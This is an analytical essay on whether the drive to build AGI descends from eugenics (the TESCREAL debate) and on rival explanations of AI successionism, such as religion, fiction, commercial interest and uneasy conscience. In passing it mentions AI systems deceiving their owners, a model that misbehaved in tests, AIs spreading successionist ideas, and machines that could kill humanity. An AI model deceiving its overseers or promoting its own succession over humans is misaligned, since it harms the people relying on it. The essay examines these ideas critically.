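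Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly collected forecasts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely various long-run outcomes of advanced AI were, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They used human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, so a researcher who thought extinction would be fine had no obvious way to say so.

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2026 that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs influence decisions that affect everyone. She found it troubling that prominent people could not agree even that humans should stay in control.

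## The charge that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, and the replies

So few people can build frontier AI that it is reasonable to ask where they got their aims. Several critics say the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from eugenics. Their opponents dispute this history, and some say it would prove nothing even if it were right.

### Intelligence as a reason to rule

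In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traced how people have used the idea of intelligence to rank one another. Plato made the then-radical proposal that philosophers should rule because of their superior minds. His pupil Aristotle used mental ability to defend the existing order, arguing that anyone who lacks reason is a slave by nature, that men generally have more reason than women, and that inferiors are better off under a master. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers claimed power by birth or divine right, and Christians valued piety above cleverness. According to Cave, Aristotle's argument became popular again when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. Galton and the intelligence testers later quantified a ranking that people already believed in.

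Eugenics therefore cannot be the origin of the idea that superior minds should rule, since Aristotle taught it about 2,200 years before Galton. Cave's history better supports the broader claim that powerful people have repeatedly described themselves as more intelligent and used this to justify their power.

Cave suggests five ways in which this past may affect the debate about AI:

- People give intelligence too much credit. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, which leaves out qualities such as diligence and altruism.
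- Fields that prize brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found this pattern in American universities in 2015, and computer science was one of those fields.
- People hope that AI will solve climate change by giving them more control over nature, although the desire for control may have helped to cause the problem.
- Commentators worry about lawyers losing their jobs and pay less attention to the poor, whom automated systems are more likely to harm.
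- People who owe their position to a reputation for intelligence fear machines that might be more intelligent than they are.

Cave offers these as lines of enquiry, and there is little evidence for most of them. The last is the most relevant to AI succession. Cave writes that powerful AI would make privileged people choose between handing their position to the machines and abandoning the belief that intelligence entitles anyone to rule. Moravec, who thought humans should give way to machines, in effect chose the first. The same belief in a ranking of minds could make one person fear superintelligence and another welcome it, so neither reaction is good evidence that someone holds the belief. Cave also suggests that people outside the elite may worry less, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them. The Pew Research Center has found that American women are more worried about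 AI than American men, which counts against this suggestion, although Pew asked about AI in general, not superintelligence.

Cave adds that this history does not discredit intelligence testing as a science, and he takes no position on general intelligence.

### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Torres published the best-known version of the charge in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argued in six steps:

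1. Eugenics came in two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. In the late twentieth century, a second wave turned to genetic engineering and other technology, and relied on individual choice.
2. Transhumanism belongs to the second wave. It forms a bundle with six other ideologies, which share its ancestry, many of its members and much of its vision of the future.
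3. The prejudices of the old eugenicists remain widespread in this movement.
4. The movement's members founded, funded and inspired the companies that are trying to build AGI, because they expect it to bring about their utopia.
5. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.
6. Researchers should stop trying to build AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks.

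The bundle's name, TESCREAL, is an acronym of the seven ideologies. They have very different connections to eugenics:

| Ideology | Main idea | Best evidence of a link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Julian Huxley popularised the word and was president of the Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Life and intelligence should expand without limit | Extropians adopted transhumanism, and some discussed race and IQ |
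| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will soon transform the world | None that is direct; Good and Vinge argued from computing |
| Cosmism | Humans should spread through space and create new kinds of mind | None that is direct |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, especially about AI | Some members have defended hereditarian claims about race |
| Effective Altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | It shares members with Rationalism |
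| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity |

The claim that these movements descend from eugenics is strong for transhumanism and weak for most of the others. Effective Altruism, for example, grew largely out of the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor. Disability-rights activists have accused Singer of eugenic thinking because he holds that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn, but his argument about poverty does not depend on that view.

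In the abstract of *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics. The first Cosmist, Nikolai Fedorov, hoped that science would one day resurrect everyone who had ever lived. That aim is very different from choosing who should be born, so a belief inherited from Fedorov does not come from Galton's eugenics.

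### Whether the seven belong together

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that the ideologies overlap so much that discussing them soon gets messy, and that the acronym makes this easier by giving them a single name.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that the label can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people will die if AI is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should settle other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both accept elections and free speech. Someone who has never heard of transhumanism could easily miss what the two sides in Silicon Valley have in common.

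Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they shared a whole creed. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about the dangers of AI but reject transhumanism. Gebru and Torres anticipated this objection. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an introduction to their paper, includes a note that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. According to Globaia, the paper's claim is about the ideologies that drive the AGI race.

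This answers Brennan as far as the paper is concerned, but it makes the charge of persisting prejudice harder to support. If the members of the seven movements disagree so much, a prejudiced statement by one of them is weak evidence of what the others think. Listing famous people who belong to several of the movements is also a poor way to show overlap, because people chosen for that reason will show a great deal of it. Such a list leaves out the effective altruist who gives money for malaria nets and never thinks about space. Surveys of effective altruists have found many who put global poverty ahead of AI.

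James Hughes, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after Gebru and Torres had presented the thesis but before they published the paper. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that the thesis leaves out a long tradition of left-wing writers who hoped that technology would free people from toil, disease and inequality. Surveys that Hughes had run in the 2000s found more left-wingers than libertarians among the association's members. The thesis does omit this tradition, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain transhumanism as the ideology of billionaires. But the tradition does much less to separate transhumanism from eugenics. Haldane, Bernal and Muller were all on the left, and some of them are among the writers who connect the two most closely.

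Hughes and Sennesh also compared Gebru and Torres's method to conspiracy theory, because it links people through acquaintances and shared funding. The comparison is fair where acquaintance is the only evidence offered. But conspiracy theorists usually suppose secret coordination, whereas Gebru and Torres rely mostly on publications and public statements, which readers can check.

### Whether the prejudices persist

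*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, charges that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". This is a claim about how common these prejudices are, but most of the evidence for it consists of individual cases, of which Bostrom's 1996 email is the best known.

Torres has often quoted another passage, from the doctoral thesis of the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead. In 2013 Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. This resembles the eugenicists' habit of valuing people by what they contribute. But Beckstead was writing about economies rather than heredity, and by his reasoning a Kenyan who moved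 to Canada would become more important to save. Effective altruists have mostly not acted on the argument. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which they strongly support, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes, most of them in Africa.

The only broad figures are about politics, from a 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which about three-quarters of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre-left. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be representative, and people on the left can also be prejudiced, as the reform eugenicists showed. Still, nobody has published a survey showing that effective altruists or AI researchers hold the old eugenicists' opinions more often than other people of similar age and education.

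In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be more or less what the eugenicists wanted: more uniform societies, less liberty, greater inequality and stronger white supremacy. A policy could have these effects even if its supporters detested racism.

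Brennan replies that longtermists have not behaved as predicted. Their philosophers discuss whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify terrible acts, but they generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape. Large funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the disagreement over priorities is mostly about facts, since someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their ethics. Longtermists' behavior is good evidence of how they have used the limited power they have had so far, but Torres is worried about what they would do with much more.

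### AGI as the movement's project

Strong evidence shows that members of these movements helped create today's AI companies. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud, put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop such companies, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know why it was started.

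These people didn't invent the ambition, however. Decades before the Extropians existed, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The later movements supplied money and urgency at a time when most AI researchers worked on narrower problems and many thought talk of human-level machines disreputable.

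Anyone who connects eugenics to AGI through these movements also has to show that the movements passed on something eugenic. The founders and their funders shared a belief that superintelligence was possible and immensely important, and that belief came mainly from Good, Vinge and Moravec. Good and Vinge had based their arguments on computers, and Moravec had rejected better breeding as too weak.

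A PBS documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, tries to make the connection more directly. In KPBS's *'Ghost in the Machine' explores AI's roots in eugenics*, the film's director, Valerie Veatch, gives two reasons for its conclusion. One is that machine learning uses statistical methods that eugenicists invented. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson did develop correlation and regression. But a speaker in the film is wrong to say that logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of an outcome, "emerged specifically out of eugenics". The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic curve to describe population growth and died in 1849, when Galton was in his twenties. Joseph Berkson, an American medical statistician, introduced the modern method in 1944 for experiments on the effects of drugs and poisons. In any case, using a formula doesn't commit anyone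 to its inventor's purposes, and opponents of eugenics used correlations too.

Veatch's other reason is that the "general" in AGI refers to general intelligence, which she calls a eugenic concept. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and war. Shane Legg later suggested it independently to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg and Goertzel wanted to distinguish machines that could do many things from "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Spearman's g, by contrast, is a pattern in the differences between people. The shared word doesn't show that one idea came from the other, although some researchers, including Legg, did look to psychologists when defining intelligence.

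### Harm and testing

Gebru and Torres also make an argument against AGI that does not involve eugenics. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system for safety.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to find tumours in chest X-rays. If the program makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the program's error rate is below one in 1,000, because a program with exactly that error rate would make no mistakes on 3,000 images only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This inference holds only if the test images are a random sample of the kind the program will meet in use. Nobody can draw such a sample for a system whose users may ask it to do anything, so a long record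 of success is weak evidence that the system will handle an unfamiliar request correctly.

The obvious reply is that people are general too, and society licenses doctors and drivers. But examiners know a great deal about how people fail, and one new doctor makes only so many decisions, while a single faulty model may make millions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Globaia's guide points out is one of several competing definitions. Since Gebru and Torres wrote, Hendrycks and colleagues have offered a more exact definition, with scores for ten abilities. The scores make it easier to say whether a machine is an AGI, but they don't measure its safety, because a system could score full marks for reasoning and still deceive its owner.

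A well-defined task doesn't guarantee a harmless system either. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated black patients' needs. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

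The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in an article published alongside the study, argued that the designers had let past discrimination into the program without using race as a variable. Her later essay *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), part of a series on the legacies of eugenics, accuses AI's leading promoters of presenting self-interest as concern for humanity. The hospital program is better evidence for her case, but it shows that a system can reproduce a racial hierarchy even when its makers have no theory of race and no interest in AGI. It also supports Gebru and Torres's advice on testing, since knowing what the program was supposed to do allowed Obermeyer's team to find the error.

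Gebru and Torres list other harms, including low pay for workers who sort violent material for AI companies, and the companies' use of artists' work without consent. These harms are well documented, but a company that only wanted to save money might cause all of them, so they are poor evidence of its ideology.

### Digital eugenics

In 2025 Torres extended the argument to "digital eugenics", the plan to do away with biology by uploading minds or building autonomous AIs. Torres cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, uploading would replace everyone, just as building autonomous AIs would.

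The analogy with eugenics is good in that eugenicists and supporters of AI succession both rank beings by their capacities and want the better ones to inherit the Earth. It is weaker in that eugenicists selected among human beings because they cared about the inheritance of a nation or race, while a person who prefers machines has given up on any human inheritance. The term also covers people with opposite hopes for themselves. Someone who pays to have her brain preserved wants to go on living, even if she is mistaken about the method. Ćirković's objection to equating transhumanism with antihumanism applies here too.

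Torres then applied the term to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of superintelligence. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that their warning conceals a plan to replace humanity.

The argument relies on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and that people who buy their book about everyone dying do not realise this.

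There is solid evidence that both men want superintelligence eventually. A 2024 report from their institute says in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", but that people should build them only once they know how to do so safely. That condition contradicts Torres's statement, as most readers would understand it, that the two want superintelligence as quickly as possible. The institute didn't hide the aim, since it published the footnote, but someone who read only the book could easily think that the two men never want anyone to build superintelligence.

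Torres also quotes remarks Yudkowsky made in conversation. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about being replaced by a better organism, only that the organism wouldn't be better. He told Daniel Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He insisted that people don't face this choice, but the remark is still strong evidence that he values some possible successors above the survival of our species. He is trying to prevent AI from replacing humanity because he expects the AIs that companies would build now to be nothing like those beings.

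Another quotation is more ambiguous. Yudkowsky imagined a future of beings living in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, and said people might have enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres takes this to mean eliminating humans. But Yudkowsky may have meant that they would move elsewhere, and in the same conversation he said he saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without a better brain.

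Terminal extinction can also happen in very different ways. If, over several centuries, everyone chose to become posthuman and no one had unmodified children, the species would disappear without anyone being killed. It would also disappear if machines murdered everyone and then prospered. A person might accept the first and do everything possible to prevent the second. Torres, however, doubts that posthumans would leave the choice to humans for long.

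Yudkowsky came closest to eugenics in the ordinary sense when he discussed children. He wondered whether it would be ethical to have a human child if one could have a transhuman child instead, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. This is a judgement about which traits parents should give their children, rather than about AI. It goes further than Agar's liberal eugenics, which left parents free to follow their own values. But Yudkowsky raised it as a moral question about parents, and did not propose that a government should decide it.

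Torres and the two authors nearly agree on what to do now. All three think that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that companies should stop trying to build one. Torres wants a permanent ban, arguing that no one could keep control of a system that continually rewrites itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a guarantee of lasting safety to a perpetual motion machine. However, physicists rule out perpetual motion with a well-tested law, and nobody has found a similar law about AI.

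### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The essay *Against TESCREALISM* argues that the thesis relies on the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief solely by its source. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a bad guide to chemistry, but chemists believe in the ring because of later experiments.

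It is a mistake to say that AGI is impossible, or that AI succession would be bad, simply because eugenicists once had similar ideas. But Gebru and Torres mostly claim that certain attitudes still exist and still do harm. If they are right, those attitudes would be just as harmful without the history. Critics of the thesis sometimes make the same mistake about its proponents. Brennan concludes that Torres's criticism "comes from an even more unappealing place", a rejection of technological progress. Torres has indeed called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan is right that ending it would be terrible for the many disabled people who rely on technology to stay alive, but that doesn't settle whether Torres is right about transhumanism.

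In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker discusses the eugenic background, but he also criticises the same people on grounds that don't depend on where their ideas came from. He argues that much of what they promise is physically unrealistic. For example, if energy use kept growing at its present rate, within 4,000 years humanity would need the output of every star in the observable universe. This is a good objection to dreams of endless growth, whoever first had them, but not to AI succession, which could happen with far less energy.

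A belief's origins do matter when it has no other support, or when the process that produced it would have done so whether or not it was true. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but once she learns that the clock has stopped, she should check another clock. She still has no reason to conclude that the time it shows is wrong.

A eugenic origin matters very little to the inevitability claim. Butler predicted a machine takeover before eugenics existed, and anyone can examine the arguments from competition and natural selection without knowing who first made them. But the evidence from history's rulers needs care. Galton used a man's eminence as his measure of ability, so in his data ability led to eminence almost by definition. Someone who believes that intelligence brings power because history's rulers seem so intelligent may be making the same circular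 argument, since people tend to call those who succeed clever. The comparison between humans and gorillas avoids this problem, because nobody uses gorillas' lack of political power to infer that they are less intelligent.

The origin matters more for the judgement that succession would be good, because no experiment can test that judgement and people who make it often appeal to a feeling that more intelligent beings matter more. Cave's history gives a reason to distrust this feeling. Slave owners and colonisers had a strong interest in believing that superior minds deserve to rule, and would have found it convincing whether or not it was true. But the wish to keep humans in charge also has a suspicious origin, since natural selection would have favoured ancestors who put their own kind first whether or not their own kind mattered more. If doubtful origins are enough to set aside one of these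 feelings, they are enough to set aside both, and each side then needs an argument. Some successionists argue that AIs might enjoy more well-being than humans, which doesn't mention intelligence and doesn't depend on whether Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society.

The genetic fallacy does not apply in the usual way to a decision about what to build, because a decision cannot be true or false. People affected by a decision can reasonably ask who made it, for what purpose, and whether anyone else had a say. The answers matter most when outsiders have to trust the decision-makers. A hospital can check an X-ray program against an error rate it set in advance, so it needn't care what the program's designers think about the future of the species. A company building AGI asks the public to rely on its judgement about what would benefit humanity, so the public has good reason to ask whether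 the company's leaders count people alive now as part of "humanity".

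## Other explanations of the belief in AI succession

Eugenics can explain part of the belief in AI succession, because anyone who ranks people by intelligence may come to rank machines above people. It poorly explains other parts, such as the expectation of immortality or a transformed world within believers' own lifetimes. Galton offered his contemporaries only abler descendants after many generations, and he thought that people would decline unless somebody intervened. Other writers trace those expectations to religion, science fiction, commercial interest, an uneasy conscience or disgust with humanity. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

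### Salvation and apocalypse

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers inherited a medieval Christian hope that the practical arts could help recover the perfection Adam had lost. He found this hope among some monks and scholars from about the ninth century and traced it through to space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, who studies religion, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about AI: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that bodies learn slowly and then die, look forward to a paradise inside computers, and expect people to enter it by uploading their minds. They also expect machines with enough computing power to resurrect the dead by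 simulating them, as *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) points out.

Galton's programme contains nothing like this. But Geraci also claims that such beliefs are "the result of" Jewish and Christian ones, and a resemblance in form is weak evidence for that. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see an "obvious influence" in the order of events. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a new one. In the AI version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines displace biological life. Moravec, however, had a practical reason for this order, since robots would have to work for people before they could manage without them. People of any religion may also dislike the thought of dying and imagine ways to avoid it.

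Some evidence of religious descent is firmer. Nikolai Fedorov, the first Cosmist, was a devout Orthodox Christian and took the idea of universal resurrection from his faith. Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man*, by the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final unity in Christ. In the same book Teilhard called for a noble form of eugenics, so a history that traces transhumanism to him still includes eugenics. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson published his criticism and praised it.

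Geraci's best test is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, natural and manufactured objects can have sacred power, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. He argues that the Japanese therefore welcome robots as partners and that Japanese books on robotics lack the apocalyptic story. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Japan also produced *Ghost in the Shell* (1989), a manga whose heroine merges with an artificial mind from the computer network.

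The religious account fits Kurzweil much better than Sutton. Believers in an apocalypse expect to be rewarded, and Kurzweil hopes to live forever. Sutton expects to die and leave the world to machines, so his view lacks the reward that consoles believers.

The parallel also does not show that the forecasts are wrong. Geraci notes in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec and Kurzweil cite real technical achievements, which anyone can check, although he also remarks that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

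### Science fiction

The influence of novels on AI executives is easier to document, because the executives say which ones they admire. Between 1987 and 2012 the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published a series of books about the Culture, a civilisation in which AIs called Minds run nearly everything and humans live for centuries in comfort. The Culture has already gone through the gentle kind of AI succession that Teslo calls handover.

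Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after spaceships in Banks's novels, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei used Banks's novel *The Player of Games* to argue that fairness and cooperation can win even in a game designed for ruthless players.

Both men run companies that own their AIs, whereas in the Culture nobody owns the Minds and there is no money. Banks summed up the Culture's politics as "socialism within, anarchy without". Musk also borrowed Banks's term "neural lace" for brain implants. In *Excession* (1996), a ship with a collection of torture instruments considers the neural lace the most exquisite of them.

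Science fiction also influenced the earlier theorists. Vinge wrote it, Good advised readers of his 1965 paper to take the genre seriously, and Moravec first published on mind uploading in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. Many later novelists have been less hopeful. Geraci mentions Charles Stross, whose machines use uploaded human minds as currency, and Cory Doctorow, who builds a murder mystery around uploading. Geraci thinks even these stories help spread the ideas by making them familiar.

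Novels can explain why people imagine benevolent machines running a galaxy without scarcity, an idea they could not have got from Galton. But they don't explain why a reader would want machines to replace humans. People who want to ban superintelligence have read many of the same books, and an executive who quotes a favourite novel might have had the same plan without it.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

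James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, attributes the belief to money and power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he argues that AI companies make AGI seem inevitable. Executives forecast it in five to twenty years, soon enough to justify enormous investment but late enough to postpone accountability. He says researchers then follow the money, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research are underfunded as a result, which makes the forecast look well founded. Each company also says that a less careful rival would win if it slowed down, which makes speed seem safe and caution seem reckless.

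Bostrom had made a similar point in 2014, when he called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, as Adam Kirsch notes in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*. But O'Sullivan's description of a predicted date that keeps moving back doesn't fit Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 since 1999, or Moravec, whose date of about 2028 is older still.

O'Sullivan asks who benefits when people believe that AGI is coming. This helps identify who might have promoted the belief, but it does not show that their interests caused it. People can also profit from forecasts that are honest and correct. In a 2025 essay, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil wrote that the only real choice was whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. They run a start-up that aims to automate all work, but they had studied trends in AI for years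 before founding it, so the belief may have led to the business.

O'Sullivan also wrote that the logic of the race rules out any genuine pause. Within a year, Amodei and Altman had called for slower progress, and OpenAI had paused some of its training and shelved a model. This counts against his claim, though he could answer that the leading companies would gain from limits that also held back their competitors. That may be true, but if racing and pausing both count as self-interest, the theory fits whatever companies do. A better guide to motive is how much someone gives up by acting. Writing an essay requires very little sacrifice, whereas shelving a finished model means giving up revenue. But OpenAI might have lost more by releasing a model that had misbehaved in tests.

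Commercial interest explains talk of inevitability better than it explains successionism. Companies have little to gain by telling their human customers that machines should replace them. In 1988, when nobody had a general AI to sell, Moravec already welcomed machines as humanity's heirs.

*On Inevitability* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that machines visibly improve faster than people do. The essay denies that superintelligence is inevitable but grants that this makes it easy to believe. Butler had noticed the same difference in 1863. According to the essay, AI systems have gone in the past five years from barely stringing a sentence together to committing cybercrime on their own. Anyone who follows the news could therefore come to expect AI to supplant humanity. The other accounts are most useful for explaining why some people believe more than the evidence supports, or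 welcome what it seems to show.

### An uneasy conscience

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) tries to explain why some people are glad that AI may replace humanity. He starts from five sources of discomfort. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it is dangerous, yet want to see themselves as heroes. They are sad that machines may make human achievements obsolete. They dread extinction, want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from the past few centuries that progress is good. They will therefore be drawn to any story in which builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future is bright.

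Nobody has to invent such a story from nothing. Kulveit thinks people put it together from ideas already in circulation, which he sorts into four groups:

- Ideas that lower the value of humanity. These include the view that we are just apes, and guilt over what people have done to animals and the environment.
- Ideas that raise the standing of AI. Here he puts appeals against speciesism, claims that AIs are or will be conscious, the description of AIs as our children, and Verdon's argument from thermodynamics.
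- Stories of inevitability, in which history or nature has already settled the outcome.
- Admiration for power and conquest, which he associates with Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

Kulveit's list does not include eugenics. The closest it comes to a ranking of minds is a remark by Faggella about a being as far above man as man is above rodents. If Kulveit is right, people could come to believe in successionism without any idea that began with Galton.

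Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common ways for AI builders to relieve the discomfort. They can also decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for good people to get there first. He adds that AIs now spread softer versions of it, such as talk of partnership between humans and machines. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* goes further and calls cultural evolution running on AIs an existential risk. In 1856 and 1857 many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophet had said that this would raise the dead, and tens of thousands starved. An idea that starves its believers tends to lose them, but AIs do not need food, so they could go on repeating an idea that was ruinous for people.

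Kulveit's account can be tested, because he says that the pressure grows as AGI approaches and is strongest among people socially close to its development. Researchers would need to question the same people before they joined an AI company and again a few years later. A single survey that found more successionists inside these companies than outside would not be enough, since people who already like the idea may be keener to work there. Researchers should also compare people who think AI very dangerous with those who don't. If a bad conscience contributes to the belief, successionism should rise mainly among people who think AI dangerous and keep building it, because engineers who never believed in the danger have much less discomfort to relieve.

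The psychology behind the account is also less secure than it once seemed. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because they had no other excuse for the lie. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of a related effect with nearly 5,000 participants in 39 laboratories. People who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion did not change their minds more than people who were told to write one, contrary to the theory's prediction. Writing the essay shifted opinions in both groups, so people may come to believe what they repeatedly say for reasons other than guilt.

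### Disgust with humanity

Some people who would accept the end of humanity have no interest in AI. In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, the poet and critic Kirsch describes two seemingly opposite movements. Transhumanists revere reason and technology and expect better minds to follow ours. Those he calls Anthropocene antihumanists think humanity should disappear, or at least lose its dominance, because it has done so much damage to nature. He argues that both movements appeal to people who want an absolute moral purpose, because both let them give life meaning by sacrificing it.

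The antihumanists don't rank beings by intelligence, and their view is nearly the opposite of Galton's. Kirsch writes that some of them think humans deserve existence less than animals, plants or even rocks do. The philosopher David Benatar, whom he quotes, sees nothing special about a world that contains rational beings, and looks forward to a time when "there will be no people".

However, a low opinion of humanity isn't enough to justify AI succession. Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a being that can suffer, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only for someone who misses it. His argument would also make it wrong to create conscious AIs. An environmentalist who resents what industry has done to rivers is also unlikely to want the planet covered in data centres. A low opinion of humanity can make its replacement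 seem less sad, and Kulveit thinks successionists use it for that purpose, but they need some other reason to prefer machines to an empty Earth.

Ćirković rejects Kirsch's pairing, saying that most living transhumanists do not consider human extinction necessary, unavoidable or desirable, and that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria, for example, did not die out when more complex cells evolved. But bacteria live in many places where larger organisms cannot. Neanderthals needed much the same food and land as our species, and they disappeared within several thousand years of our species' arrival in Europe, though researchers disagree about the cause.

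### A lineage for the critics

A blogger has proposed a similar intellectual ancestry for Gebru and Torres, with an acronym longer than TESCREAL. The blogger claims that their attacks on technological utopias echo Christian theologians of the early and middle twentieth century, whose ideas go back to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism, and that the two critics need not be aware of this. The post cited almost no sources, and one reader asked whether it was satire.

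One could just as easily construct a religious ancestry for the rationalists, and with better documents. Rationalists often use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, which is named after Thomas Bayes, a Presbyterian minister. Another minister, Richard Price, published the theorem after Bayes's death. Price hoped it would support an argument for God's existence, and he believed that human progress was leading to the thousand years of peace foretold in the Bible. These connections are all real, but people can use the theorem without sharing Price's hopes.

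### Observations that would separate the accounts

Most of these accounts, including descent from eugenics, fit the same handful of famous people. To choose between them, researchers would need evidence about many less famous ones:

- For descent from eugenics, people who think a high IQ gives some humans a better claim to power would also be the likeliest to welcome AI successors, even among those with similar views on religion and technology.
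- For religion, AI researchers who grew up with stories of the end of the world would expect salvation from AI more often than colleagues at the same laboratories who did not.
- For science fiction, people's hopes for AI would match the novels they read when young, including details that neither the technology nor their religion suggests.
- For commercial interest, executives would call AGI inevitable more often after acquiring shares in an AI company, and less often after selling them.
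- For an uneasy conscience, successionism would increase after people joined AI companies, but mainly among those who already thought the work dangerous.
- For disgust with humanity, a low opinion of human beings would predict support for AI succession even among people who attach no special value to intelligence.
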